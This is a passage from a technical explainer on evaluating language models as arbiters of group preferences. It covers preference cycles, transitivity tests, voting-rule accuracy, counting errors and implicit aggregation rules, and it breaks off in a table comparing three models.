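If an arbiter estimates how many people prefer each option, the triple table leaves out much of its answer. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, GPT-4-Turbo had the same share of inconsistent triples in two settings, but it was more inconsistent in one of them by a measure that included the strength of its preferences.

The cyclic part from the Hodge decomposition provides a way to compare the sizes. With three options, the comparison is a simple division:

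coefficient = arbiter's cyclic part ÷ population's cyclic part

For the arbiter that estimates each of the three blocs' majorities at 52 to 48, this ratio is 4 ÷ 33⅓, or 0.12, so the arbiter has kept the cycle but removed 88% of its strength.

With more options, the cyclic part can differ from pair to pair. The tester multiplies the arbiter's cyclic part by the population's for each pair, adds up the products, and divides by the sum of the population's squared cyclic parts. This *projection coefficient* gives the multiple of the population's cyclic part that comes closest to the arbiter's. Subtracting that multiple from the arbiter's cyclic part leaves the part that is misplaced.

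Suppose a population of six options has a cyclic part of 30 votes around the loop a, b, c and none elsewhere:

| Arbiter's cyclic part | Coefficient | Misplaced remainder |
|---|---|---|
| 30 around a, b, c | 1 | None |
| 15 around a, b, c | 0.5 | None |
| 45 around a, b, c | 1.5 | None |
| 30 around a, b, c in the opposite direction | −1 | None |
| 15 around a, b, c and 30 around d, e, f | 0.5 | 30 around d, e, f |
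| 30 around a, b, d | 0.33 | Most of the cyclic part |

If the coefficient is between zero and one, the arbiter has removed some of the cyclic part. If it is above one, the arbiter has exaggerated the cyclic part, and if it is negative, the arbiter has reversed it. In the last row, the arbiter's loop is the wrong one, but the coefficient is still positive because both loops include a over b. The tester should therefore check the triple table before concluding that an arbiter found the right cycle.

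If the population's cyclic part is zero, the coefficient is undefined, so the tester can report the size of the arbiter's cyclic part instead. Even a ranking can have a cyclic part if its margins don't add up, so a coefficient below one doesn't always mean that the arbiter hid a cycle.

### Comparing like with like

The coefficient is misleading if the population's preferences are margins and the arbiter's answers are only yes or no. As shares of the electorate, the three blocs' margins are 0.34, 0.36 and 0.30, which add up to 1 around the loop. If yes is coded as 1 and no as −1, an arbiter that correctly names all three majorities has a total of 3. Its coefficient is therefore 3, as if it had exaggerated the cycle threefold. An arbiter that answers from the ranking a, b, c has a total of 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so its coefficient is a perfect 1 even though it hides the cycle.

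Coding the majorities as 1 or −1 too gives more sensible results:

| Arbiter's answers | Coefficient against margins | Coefficient against coded majorities |
|---|---|---|
| All three majorities | 3 | 1 |
| Ranking a, b, c | 1 | ⅓ |

The ranking gets a perfect score because its total around the loop equals the population's. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) codes each voter's preference as 1 or −1 and averages the codes to get the population's margins. Every voter in the three blocs has a total of 1 around the loop, so the population's total is also 1. An arbiter that copies any one of these voters will match the population's cyclic part exactly while reporting no cycle.

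Even in the right-hand column, the ranking scores ⅓ instead of zero, because yes-or-no answers give a perfect ranking a cyclic part. The triple table is therefore better for yes-or-no answers, and the coefficient should be used only to compare estimated margins with real ones.

Many researchers instead measure preferences as *log-odds*, the logarithm of the votes for an option divided by the votes against it, which changes the results. Suppose a scoring model gives three options scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the gaps between scores are log-odds. These add up to zero around the loop, so the model has no cyclic part. But the same scores predict majorities of about 73%, 73% and 88%, which give margins of 46, 46 and −76 points around the loop, and these add up to 16. Log-odds also become infinite when an arbiter predicts a unanimous vote, so margins are safer for arbiters that may be overconfident.

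### Giving less weight to near-ties

The three error rates do not distinguish a cycle that depends on a two-vote lead from one whose smallest lead is 30 votes. One alternative, used by Dong and colleagues, is to count a cycle only if every majority in it exceeds 50% by a chosen amount. With a threshold of 15 percentage points, the three-bloc cycle just qualifies, because its smallest majority is 65%.

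*Beyond Arrow* (2026) measures the strength of each cycle instead. It treats measures of performance, such as accuracy and speed, as voters that compare AI models, and finds cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects in a benchmark. It assigns each cycle a "buffer", which is the smallest of the score gaps that support the cycle. A cycle with a small buffer could disappear after a slight change in the scores.

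A tester can adapt this idea by weighting each triple by the smallest total margin an arbiter would have to reverse to create or remove a cycle. A cycle's weight is its smallest margin. A ranking x, y, z becomes a cycle if the arbiter reverses either x over z alone or both x over y and y over z, so its weight is the smaller of those two totals. On the council, 20% beats 30% by one vote, 30% beats 10% by one, and 20% beats 10% by three, so the triple's weight is 2, the sum of the two one-vote margins.

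Suppose a test has two cycles, one with a smallest margin of 30 votes and the other with a smallest margin of 2, and the arbiter removes only the second. The ordinary removed rate is 50%, while the weighted rate is 2/32, or about 6%. The weighted rate is a better guide to how badly the arbiter misrepresents the population. But when the arbiter has all the ballots, a 51–49 majority is as certain as a 65–35 one, and weighting could obscure whether the arbiter tends to force close contests into a ranking. The ordinary rate should probably come first, with the weighted rate as a supplement.

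### One score or several

A single score can hide the kind of error an arbiter makes, although it makes arbiters easier to rank. In Liu and colleagues' data, the summary preserved the presence or absence of a cycle in 68% of profiles. A summary that removed every cycle and added none would have scored 65%, because 65% of the profiles had no cycle.

Averaging the success rates for cyclic and acyclic triples corrects for that imbalance. On the cyclic reference profile, however, the Borda ranker would then score 50% and the coin-flipper about 44%, even though the Borda ranker never adds a cycle and the coin-flipper adds one to an acyclic triple a quarter of the time.

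The kind of error also affects whether feedback can fix it. Hosseini and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b feedback on their failed solutions and up to two more attempts. This helped substantially with house-exchange problems, where the models had usually proposed a solution they could revise. It barely helped with matching problems, because the models tended to declare that no solution existed, which left them nothing to revise.

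Any single score also requires deciding how serious each kind of error is. Suppose one arbiter removes 10% of cycles and has an added rate of 2%, while another removes 40% and has an added rate of 12%. If the two rates count equally, the second arbiter is better. If the added rate counts five times as much, the first is better. A tester who needs a single score should choose the weights before seeing the results and publish the separate rates alongside the score.

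## Telling incoherence from random variation

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so an arbiter can give different answers to the same question. If it adds cycles to 5% of acyclic triples, it may have misread the electorate, or it may have read every ballot correctly and occasionally given a wrong answer by chance.

Suppose the majorities rank a, b, c, and the arbiter gets each pair wrong 10% of the time, independently. It can produce a cycle in two ways:

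- It reverses only a over c: 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 8.1%
- It reverses a over b and b over c, but not a over c: 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9%

An arbiter with a consistent view of the electorate therefore produces a cycle 9% of the time. If every pair has the same error rate e, the chance of a cycle is e × (1 − e), which reaches 25% when the answers are coin tosses (e = 0.5).

A judge may make more errors between options that are close together in its ranking. Pokharel and colleagues analyse a standard model of this pattern. If the judge confuses neighbouring options 10% of the time, it confuses options two places apart only 1.2% of the time, and three neighbouring options form a cycle about 2% of the time. Most triples in a long list contain options that are far apart, so under this model the inconsistency rate should fall towards zero as the list grows. In their data from language models, the rate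 stayed about the same, which suggests that errors between closely ranked options were not the main source of cycles.

Coin tosses are a poor baseline for judging whether an arbiter's choices are consistent. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2010) criticises psychologists who treat people as consistent unless they produce more cycles than random answers would. With five options, 88% of random answer sets fail to form a ranking, so an arbiter whose answers failed to form one 80% of the time would still count as consistent.

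### Order, labels and wording

Some variation has a cause that the tester can control. Suppose an arbiter leans towards the ranking a, b, c, picking the higher option of each pair 60% of the time, but naming an option first adds 20 percentage points to its chances. The order of the questions then decides what the tester sees:

| Questions | a over b | b over c | c over a | Most common answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
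| "a or b?", "b or c?", "c or a?" | 80% | 80% | 60% | Cycle |
| "b or a?", "c or b?", "a or c?" | 40% | 40% | 20% | Opposite cycle |
| Average of both orders | 60% | 60% | 40% | Ranking a, b, c |

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2017), in *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation*, use the same comparison between orders to separate position bias from the ranking and cyclic parts of people's judgments. They suggest treating a large bias as a sign of a careless worker. But position bias isn't always harmful. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models favoured a position only when the two investment portfolios were identical, so the bias didn't affect the outcome.

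Labels and wording can cause the same trouble, for example if an arbiter favours the letter A. To separate these effects from incoherence, a tester can:

1. Ask about every pair many times, in a new conversation each time.
2. Name each option first equally often.
3. Assign the labels at random.
4. Use the same wording for every pair, and analyse any alternative wording separately.

Each repeat needs a new conversation because an arbiter that can see its earlier answers may try to match them. If the answers are independent, the number of times the arbiter picks a over b follows a binomial distribution, so the tester can calculate how much that number should vary by chance. If the developer has switched off the model's randomness, repeating an identical prompt is useless, but the tester can shuffle the ballots between runs instead.

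### Consistency within a run and stability between runs

An arbiter can be consistent every time and still give a different answer every time. Pokharel and colleagues therefore measure two things: how few cycles a set of judgments contains, and how closely the rankings from separate runs agree. Neither determines the other, as these arbiters show:

| | Same result in every run | Different results between runs |
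|---|---|---|
| No cycles within a run | Ranks the options by Borda score | Picks a random ranking, then answers from it |
| Cycles within a run | Reports the same cycle every time | Tosses a coin for every pair |

An arbiter that correctly reports the three blocs' majorities belongs in the bottom left cell. Pokharel and colleagues treat cycles as a fault because their models rank people by need and have no electorate's cycles to reproduce.

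The researchers tested three small open models on records of homeless households in St. Louis and of emergency patients in Boston. In each of two runs, they asked each model which case should have priority in a random 40% of the pairs, then combined its answers into a ranking. The table gives the coefficient of consistency and then the agreement between runs, which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders.

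| Cases | DeepSeek-R1 8B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 561 homeless young people | 0.85, 0.89 | 0.92, 0.92 | 0.84, 0.92 |
| 698 homeless families | 0.82, 0.88 | 0.87, 0.88 | 0.79, 0.93 |
| 500 emergency patients | 0.84, 0.90 | 0.90, 0.89 | 0.82, 0.90 |

Llama was the most consistent model on all three sets and on a fourth set of 325 single adults. Qwen was the most stable on all four, although it was usually the least consistent. Its lead in stability was clear for families but tiny for young people and emergency patients, where two runs are too few to rule out chance.

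Runs disagreed partly because they asked about different pairs. In a simulation with 30 options, agreement between two runs rose from about 0.55 when each used 20% of the pairs to 1 when both used all of them, while the estimated consistency hardly changed. More comparisons can therefore make a ranking more repeatable without making the judgments less cyclic.

### Noise around a single ranking

If an arbiter has one underlying ranking and makes random errors, its choice probabilities should be transitive. *Weak stochastic transitivity* requires that if it picks a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, it also picks a over c at least half the time. *Strong stochastic transitivity* requires that, under the same conditions, the rate for a over c is at least as high as the larger of the other two rates. If those are 70% and 60%, it must pick a over c at least 70%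 of the time.

Strong stochastic transitivity holds whenever each option has a fixed score, independent noise from the same distribution is added to each score, and the option with the higher result wins. An arbiter can violate it without having cyclic preferences. For example, an arbiter that picks a over b 75% of the time, b over c 75% and a over c 51% violates it, because 51% is less than 75%, but still favours the ranking a, b, c.

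In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young tested whether noise of this kind could explain the choices of seven open models. Each model compared every pair within four sets of 50: jokes, pedestrians whom a runaway car might hit, American cities (by population) and radioactive isotopes (by half-life). The researchers used four wordings of the question, presented the options in both orders and labelled them with random letters.

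The researchers scored each item by its average win rate. They then fitted a curve in which the higher-scoring item's chance of winning never fell as the gap in scores grew, and simulated 1,000 sets of answers from it. In nearly every case, the models' real answers violated strong stochastic transitivity by more than the simulated ones did. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

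The excess persisted when the researchers analysed each combination of wording and order separately, so those two factors can't fully explain it. But its size ranged from about 9 percentage points for OLMo 3 7B on the pedestrians to 0.02 points for Qwen 3.6 35B on the cities. The test also uses average win rates to approximate the true scores, and this approximation works best when the scores are close together.

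### Several rankings inside one model

Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's cycles may arise the same way a population's do. In their mixture model, some answers are decided by coin toss, and each of the others comes from one of up to five sets of scores, drawn with fixed probabilities. To test the mixture model, they hid all the answers about a fifth of the pairs and predicted them from the rest, repeating this for each fifth. In most cases the mixture predicted the hidden answers at least as well as a single set of scores. The gains were largest for isotopes and pedestrians, and small or absent for cities and jokes.

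Several rankings don't have to represent several value systems. Denver is the nineteenth-largest American city, but two of the rankings fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third, and the one with the most weight placed it forty-first. The researchers call this structured confusion.

The mixture also does not explain some violations. Gemma 3 12B needed only one set of scores for jokes, cities and isotopes, yet it violated strong stochastic transitivity on all three by more than expected from noise. The researchers acknowledge that errors linked across items could look like a mixture, and that they have no independent evidence that the separate rankings exist inside the models.

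Repeating the questions may not remove an arbiter's cycles. Suppose the arbiter behaves like the voter switcher, answering each question for a newly drawn voter. On the three blocs, one pass through the three pairs produces a cycle a third of the time. If the tester asks each question hundreds of times and keeps the most common answer, a cycle becomes almost certain. The same procedure removes nearly every cycle when an arbiter has one ranking and makes independent slips 10% of the time.

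The tester should score single runs as well as pooled answers. If the electorate has no cycle, one that remains after pooling is a systematic error, perhaps from mixed rankings. With the three blocs, pooling could make an arbiter that merely copies random voters appear to report the cycle reliably.

### A transitivity test of moral judgments

Another test avoids repeated sampling. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two acts was morally worse and read the probabilities each model assigned to the answers "1" and "2". Each act violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care. They used six groups of acts, from most to least severe, and presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 probabilities for each model.

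A set fits one ranking if the model gives the higher-ranked principle a probability of at least 50% on every pair, and fits it decisively if that probability is at least 90% on every pair. It fits a mixture if some weighting of the 5,040 possible rankings reproduces all 21 probabilities.

| Model | One ranking | One ranking, decisively | Mixture of rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
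| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

Random answers would form a ranking of seven principles only 0.24% of the time, so 36 rankings out of 60 is far better than chance. A single circular triad is enough to fail. GPT-5.2 failed twice, each time with one cycle among authority, emotional care and loyalty. These cycles appeared in the same group of acts and in both orders of the options. DeepSeek formed a cycle among the same three principles in that group, again in both orders. Neither sampling noise nor option order explains these cycles.

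The order of the options had a large effect elsewhere. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity group, reversing it changed the ranking or the list of violations. In one group, Grok ranked physical care first with one order and second to last with the other.

Averaging hid much of this. When the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. One of the four was Gemini, which had not fitted a mixture in any individual set. An average of mixtures is always a mixture, so averaging can produce a fit to a mixture but cannot remove one. The paper says the averaged rankings matched none of the individual ones, but its results list GPT-5.2's averaged ranking for the fourth severity group, in both orders.

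These results seem to conflict with those of Chawla and colleagues, who found mixtures useful, but the two studies used different standards. A mixture can predict answers better than a single ranking without reproducing every probability exactly. Chawla and colleagues also fitted their mixtures to answers pooled across wordings and orders, which may have made a mixture fit more easily.

All five models answered without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to an arbiter that reasons about the ballots before replying. The acts also differed in severity within each group, so the rankings may reflect severity as well as the principles.

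### The triangle condition

A sum can show whether repeated answers could have come from a mixture of rankings. Anyone with a strict, consistent ranking agrees with exactly one or two of the statements "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a". In any population of such people, the shares who agree with each statement must therefore add up to between 1 and 2, which is called the *triangle condition*. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* that with up to five options, a mixture of rankings can produce a given set of pairwise choice probabilities exactly when every triple meets this condition. Larger sets need further conditions, which is why Wasson and colleagues checked all 5,040 rankings.

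| Arbiter | a over b | b over c | c over a | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies a random voter from the three blocs | 67% | 68% | 65% | 2.00 |
| Is certain of the three blocs' majorities | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.00 |
| Ranks a, b, c but often errs on a and c | 95% | 95% | 20% | 2.10 |
| Reports the cycle or its reverse, equally often | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.50 |

The three-bloc electorate reaches exactly 2 because every voter agrees with two of the statements. An arbiter that is certain of all three majorities reaches 3, so its answers can't be draws from any population of consistent voters. It is still right every time, because reporting what most voters prefer is a different task from answering as one of them would.

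A violation doesn't prove that a cycle exists either. The arbiter in the third row has a single ranking and most often gives the answers that fit it, but it makes more mistakes on one pair than on the other two combined. Meeting the condition doesn't prove consistency, since the arbiter in the last row meets it comfortably even though every run contains a cycle. For this reason, Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, objects to using either the triangle condition or weak stochastic transitivity to compare theories that allow mixed preferences.

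The remedy is to keep each run's answers together instead of reducing them to three percentages. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) gave people each choice 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. If someone gives contradictory answers to the same choice within a session, one is probably an error, while a change that lasts a whole session suggests that their preference changed. A tester could likewise ask an arbiter about every pair twice per run.

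The sum also depends on *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are. Song and colleagues varied it from 0.2 to 2 when they tested 20 models on choices between gambles. Suppose a model gives each preference in a cycle a probability of 60% at a temperature of 1, for a sum of 1.8. At 0.2, each probability rises to about 88% and the sum to about 2.65. The model now violates the condition, although its most likely answers are the same.

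The condition is most useful for checking an arbiter's estimates of vote shares. If the arbiter estimates that 75% of voters prefer a to b, 75% prefer b to c and 75% prefer c to a, the shares sum to 2.25. No set of complete, strict ballots could produce those figures, so at least one is wrong, and the tester can tell without consulting the answer key.

### How many repeats are enough

Suppose an arbiter adds a cycle to a particular acyclic triple in 5% of runs. One added cycle is enough to show that its rate isn't zero, so the tester needs enough runs to be likely to see one. The chance of seeing none in n independent runs is 0.95ⁿ:

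| Runs | Chance of seeing no added cycle |
|---|---|
| 10 | 60% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 58 | 5.1% |
| 59 | 4.8% |

The tester needs 59 runs of the three pairs, or 177 questions, for a 95% chance of catching the arbiter. Judging each order of presentation separately doubles that to 354. Checking 59 triples in a single run is not a substitute, because one wrong answer can affect several triples.

A cycle rate above zero may be due only to random slips. If the arbiter gets each pair wrong 2% of the time, it will add a cycle in 0.02 × 0.98, or about 2%, of runs. Distinguishing that cycle rate from one of 5% takes about 200 runs. If the tester decides in advance that eight or more cycles are too many to be random, an arbiter with a 2% cycle rate will reach that number about 5% of the time, and one with a 5% rate about 79% of the time.

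## Whether language models apply a named voting rule correctly

If an arbiter reports no cycle in an electorate that has one, it may have forced the majorities into a ranking or miscounted the ballots. A low fidelity score is therefore hard to interpret until the tester knows whether the arbiter can count ballots correctly.

Applying a rule takes more than counting. Suppose a tester asks for the Copeland winner in the three-bloc electorate. An arbiter might know that Copeland's rule always elects a Condorcet winner if there is one, work out that each option here wins one pairwise contest and loses one, and recognise that the result is a three-way tie, so that naming *a* alone would be wrong. An arbiter can do any one of these and fail at the others, so each needs its own test.

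### Knowing what a rule guarantees

Peters (2026), in *Social Choice Quiz Results*, gave ten language models 25 multiple-choice questions, all in a single prompt. A question could have several correct options, and a model got the point only if it picked all of them and no others.

| Model | Score out of 25 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (two attempts) | 17 and 16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | 12 each |
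| Grok, o3 | 8 each |
| Mistral | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 |

These totals understate how well the better models answer questions about voting. Only 15 of the questions are about voters' rankings and rules that elect one winner. The others cover committees, dividing goods and sharing out seats in a parliament. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 14 of the 15 right, and the four models with 12 points got between 9 and 11. One of the questions about seats also seems to be mislabelled, since no model got the point for it.

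All the models did well on the facts that matter most for cycles. None of their answers accepted the false claim that an election with three candidates always has a Condorcet winner, and all of them correctly stated that one always exists when an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences.

None of the quiz questions includes a set of ballots, however, so the quiz tests knowledge about voting rules rather than the ability to count votes. One question asks whether Borda always elects a candidate whom a majority ranks first. Both Claude models gave the textbook answer, a plain no, and lost the point because Borda always does so when there are only two candidates. A model can learn such facts without being able to add up Borda scores, which a ten-line program can do.

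### Carrying out the procedure

*STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of economic reasoning, was an early test of whether language models can apply a named voting rule. It includes multiple-choice questions about plurality, Borda and Copeland winners. The best of 14 models, GPT-4 Turbo, got 64% of the whole benchmark right, but that figure also covers arithmetic, game theory and many other topics.

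Multiple-choice questions can overstate how well a model carries out a voting rule. When Hosseini and colleagues asked the open model gpt-oss-120b how many people preferred one option to another, it sometimes picked the right number from a list but never gave the exact number when it had to write its own answer.

A more detailed study comes from research on recommending films, restaurants and the like to groups. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Growing Group Complexity*, explained the procedure in every prompt, so a model didn't have to know the rule beforehand. They created 1,000 fictitious groups of two, four or eight people, who gave random ratings from 0 to 10 to 5, 10, 25 or 50 items. For each group, they picked one of four rules at random:

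- *Additive utilitarian* picks the item with the highest total rating.
- *Approval voting* picks the item with the most ratings above a threshold.
- *Least misery* picks the item whose lowest rating is highest.
- *Most pleasure* picks the item with the highest single rating.

None of these is a rule for rankings, so the results don't transfer directly to Borda or Copeland. But the task is similar, since the model has to read a table, calculate a value for each option and compare the results.

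The researchers tested four small open models, compressed to run on a local computer. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B were both right for 56% of the groups, Mistral 7B for 73%, and Phi-4, the largest with 14 billion parameters, for 83%. Phi-4 was nearly perfect with up to 80 ratings. All four models got worse from 100 ratings onwards.

Worked examples helped a great deal. For the groups with 50 items, the researchers gave Phi-4 three other groups with the correct answers:

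| Ratings in the table | Rule explained | Rule explained, with three examples |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74% | 93% |
| 200 | 53% | 92% |
| 400 | 40% | 71% |
| All groups with 50 items | 57% | 85% |

The examples helped Phi-4 even though they lengthened the prompt and didn't shorten the calculation, so the amount of data can't be the only cause of its errors. Its approach to the task was probably part of the problem. Asking for an explanation (59%) or replacing the item labels with film titles (53%) made little difference, but the layout of the ratings mattered.

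These findings, which come from small models of their time, are good evidence that accuracy at one size doesn't predict accuracy at another, but they don't show where a current model would start to fail.

### An overlap score favours long answers

Random ratings often leave several items tied for the win. Waterschoot and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared at least one item with the correct list, reasoning that a group needs only one recommendation.

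This lets a model score better by listing more items. Suppose five of 50 items tie. Naming one item at random succeeds 10% of the time, naming four succeeds 35%, and naming all 50 always succeeds. The correct lists had 2.87 items on average, while Mistral's had 3.80. Mistral was the most accurate of the four models at 100 and 200 ratings, and the researchers acknowledge that its long answers may partly explain this. Phi-4's lists averaged 2.36 items, so its 83% is more trustworthy.

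The scoring also affects the comparison between rules. The models did best on most pleasure (82%), followed by approval voting (69%), additive utilitarian (62%) and least misery (58%). But most pleasure produces many ties. If every whole number from 0 to 10 is equally likely, a group of eight will give at least one 10 to about 27 of 50 items. All 27 count as correct, so a model that picked an item at random would be right more than half the time.

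A tester evaluating an arbiter should also record how often its answer matches the winning set exactly. Three of the four models listed too few items, which suggests that they missed ties, and an overlap score can't detect that.

### Newer models and larger electorates

Models can apply named rules perfectly when a profile has only two people, as *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* found. No published test appears to measure how well frontier models apply them to hundreds of ballots. The closest evidence is the counting task from Hosseini and colleagues, because a Copeland winner depends entirely on such counts. The earlier results for this task came from ballots with ties. These are for complete ballots without any:

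| Model | Exact count, 50 people and 50 options | Exact count, 100 people and 100 options | Average error when wrong, 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 40% | 2.8 votes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 57% | 4.5 votes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 13% | 2.6 votes |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0% | 0% | 27.7 votes |

When reading a single ballot with 100 options, all four models were right every time about which of two options the person preferred. But counting how many of 100 people prefer one option to the other takes 100 such comparisons. If each has an independent 99% chance of being right, only about 37% of counts will be free of mistakes.

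*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) similarly assumes that when a language model counts with written reasoning, every step has some chance of failing. For answers given without reasoning, it assumes that the random error grows in proportion to the number being counted. Under either assumption, a better language model can count further before it fails, but it will still fail if the electorate is large enough.

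How much a small miscount matters depends on the rule. In the three-bloc electorate, an arbiter could misread several ballots and still report every majority correctly, but a single misread ballot can change the Borda winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the same point about neural networks trained to imitate voting rules, and adds that some properties of a rule matter only in rare profiles. A network could therefore imitate a rule well on most profiles and still violate those properties. A tester should compare profiles where changing one ballot would change the winner with similar profiles where it would not.

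Hosseini and colleagues tested models on problems about allocating houses and matching partners. The models often identified the standard algorithm but failed to carry it out, particularly in problems with 30 people.

### Finding the best ballot

A strategic voter has to apply a rule repeatedly to work out which option would win after each ballot they could cast. The benchmark by Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues sets this task for plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland, in elections with five voters and three to five options. With five options, there are 120 possible rankings to consider.

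The paper gives a smaller example, which uses plurality with ties broken in the order a, b, c. One voter ranks a > b > c, another ranks b > c > a, and the model's voter ranks c > b > a. If the model's voter votes honestly, all three options tie and a wins. If the voter puts b first instead, b wins, and the voter prefers b to a.

There are no results for language models yet, but the paper calculates how often random ballots would succeed. When a beneficial manipulation exists, a random ballot is one 22% of the time overall, 13% under Borda and 30% under instant runoff. A model that succeeded 25% of the time would be worse than chance under instant runoff but nearly twice as good as chance under Borda.

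A success rate well above chance would be strong evidence that a model can simulate the rule, but failure would be harder to interpret. One of the four prompts includes an instruction to vote according to true preferences, and another includes a reminder that honesty is important, so a model might do the calculation correctly and still vote honestly. All four prompts call for only a ballot, and the limit of 256 tokens (short pieces of text) leaves little room to work through the calculation.

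The benchmark also counts any valid ballot that differs from the true ranking as an attempt at manipulation. Under plurality, swapping second and third place can't affect the result, but if no beneficial manipulation existed, the benchmark would still record the swap as a false manipulation. A model that copied its ranking wrongly would appear to be bad at strategy. It is simpler to give an arbiter all the ballots and ask who wins, and to save the strategic task for models that can already identify the winner.

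### When the model writes a program

Running code removes most of the difficulty of large profiles, as Hosseini and colleagues found for preference questions with a definite answer. *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026) tested models on counting events in long records of AI agents' actions. When a model read the whole record, its accuracy on one kind of count fell from 100% to 80% as the average number of events rose from 14 to 53. Across all 645 questions, a memory system designed to compute such totals with code raised accuracy from 82.8% to 93.8%. Neither study tested a named voting rule, but most rules require no harder arithmetic.

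A model that writes a correct program passes the test if the question is whether people can rely on the whole system to find the winner, since we don't expect election officials to add up votes in their heads either. The result doesn't show how the model performs without code, so testers should report results with and without code separately.

A program can also work on most profiles and fail on a few. Consider instant runoff with these 100 voters:

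| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 40 | a, b, c |
| 30 | b, c, a |
| 30 | c, b, a |

Options b and c tie for the fewest first choices. If the program removes b, then c beats a by 60 to 40. If it removes c, then b beats a by the same margin. Python's `min` function returns the first of any tied values, so a program that lists the options alphabetically would remove b and elect c. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues remove the tied option lowest in a fixed order of priority. If that order is a, b, c, their program would remove c and elect b. Neither program would report an error or indicate that the winner depends on how the tie is broken.

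Models may not detect such gaps in the instructions. In house-exchange problems with ties, Hosseini and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 always used the same algorithm when a solution existed, and that whether its answer was right depended almost entirely on how it broke ties. When models wrote code for exchange and matching problems, they often checked whether a solution existed, but they included no such check for preference questions that the ballots left open.

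The tester can run the model's program on hidden profiles that include ties at every stage, incomplete ballots and one-vote margins. If the program passes, the tester still needs to check whether the model copies the ballots into it accurately, and whether the model writes a program when nobody suggests one.

The model's final answer also has to match the program's output. A program may print that a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, and the model may still tell the user that the group's order of preference is a, b, c. If the tester saves the output, this error is easy to distinguish from a miscount. If the model doesn't use code, the tester can get similar evidence by asking for the vote counts as well as the group's preference. For example, an arbiter may correctly report that c beats a by 65 votes to 35 but still rank a above c, which hides the cycle.

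## Which rule a model follows when none is named

People who ask an AI system to choose for a group usually say what everyone wants and ask for a recommendation, without naming a voting rule. The system still combines the preferences somehow, and a tester can try to infer how by comparing its choices with the winners under known rules.

### Inferring a rule from choices

The three-bloc electorate is little use for this, because plurality, Borda and instant runoff all elect a. The tester needs profiles on which the rules disagree. Ambuehl and Bernheim (2021), in *Interpreting the Will of the People*, used such profiles to study how people choose for others. One number, s, describes a whole family of rules for three options. First place is worth 1 point, last place nothing, and second place s points. Plurality sets s at 0 and Borda at ½, while veto, which elects the option with the fewest last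 places, sets it at 1. Two of their profiles show how choices can reveal s:

| Ballots | Points for b | Points for c | b wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 rank a, b, c and 3 rank c, b, a | 5s | 3 | s is above 0.6 |
| 1 ranks a, b, c and 4 rank c, b, a | 5s | 4 | s is above 0.8 |

An arbiter that picks b from the first profile and c from the second behaves as if second place were worth between 0.6 and 0.8 points.

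That doesn't mean the arbiter adds up points. Different methods can produce the same choices, so agreement with a rule is not evidence of following it. Here are two people's ratings of five options, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Option c has the highest total, and d wins under least misery because its lowest rating is higher than any other option's lowest rating. An arbiter that picks c may be adding up the ratings or just picking the option with the highest single rating. One that picks d may be protecting the less satisfied user or multiplying the two ratings. More profiles can eliminate some of these explanations but never all of them. Even with five voters and three options, Ambuehl and Bernheim count about 3 × 10³⁵ possible rules that treat voters alike and options alike.

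### What three models chose

The ratings above come from *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, in which Yuxuan Du tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Each model recommended one of five options to two users. Half of the 2,000 profiles had random ratings, and half had real ones from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. In 600 profiles of each kind, the highest total and least misery gave different winners.

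Each profile appeared with three prompts. One didn't mention who should decide how to combine the preferences. Another reserved that decision for the users and told the model to consult them if reasonable approaches led to different choices. The last let the model choose an approach and asked for a brief explanation. The table shows how often the models committed to one option when the two rules disagreed:

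| Who decides how to combine preferences | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | 93.3% | 97.9% | 96.1% |
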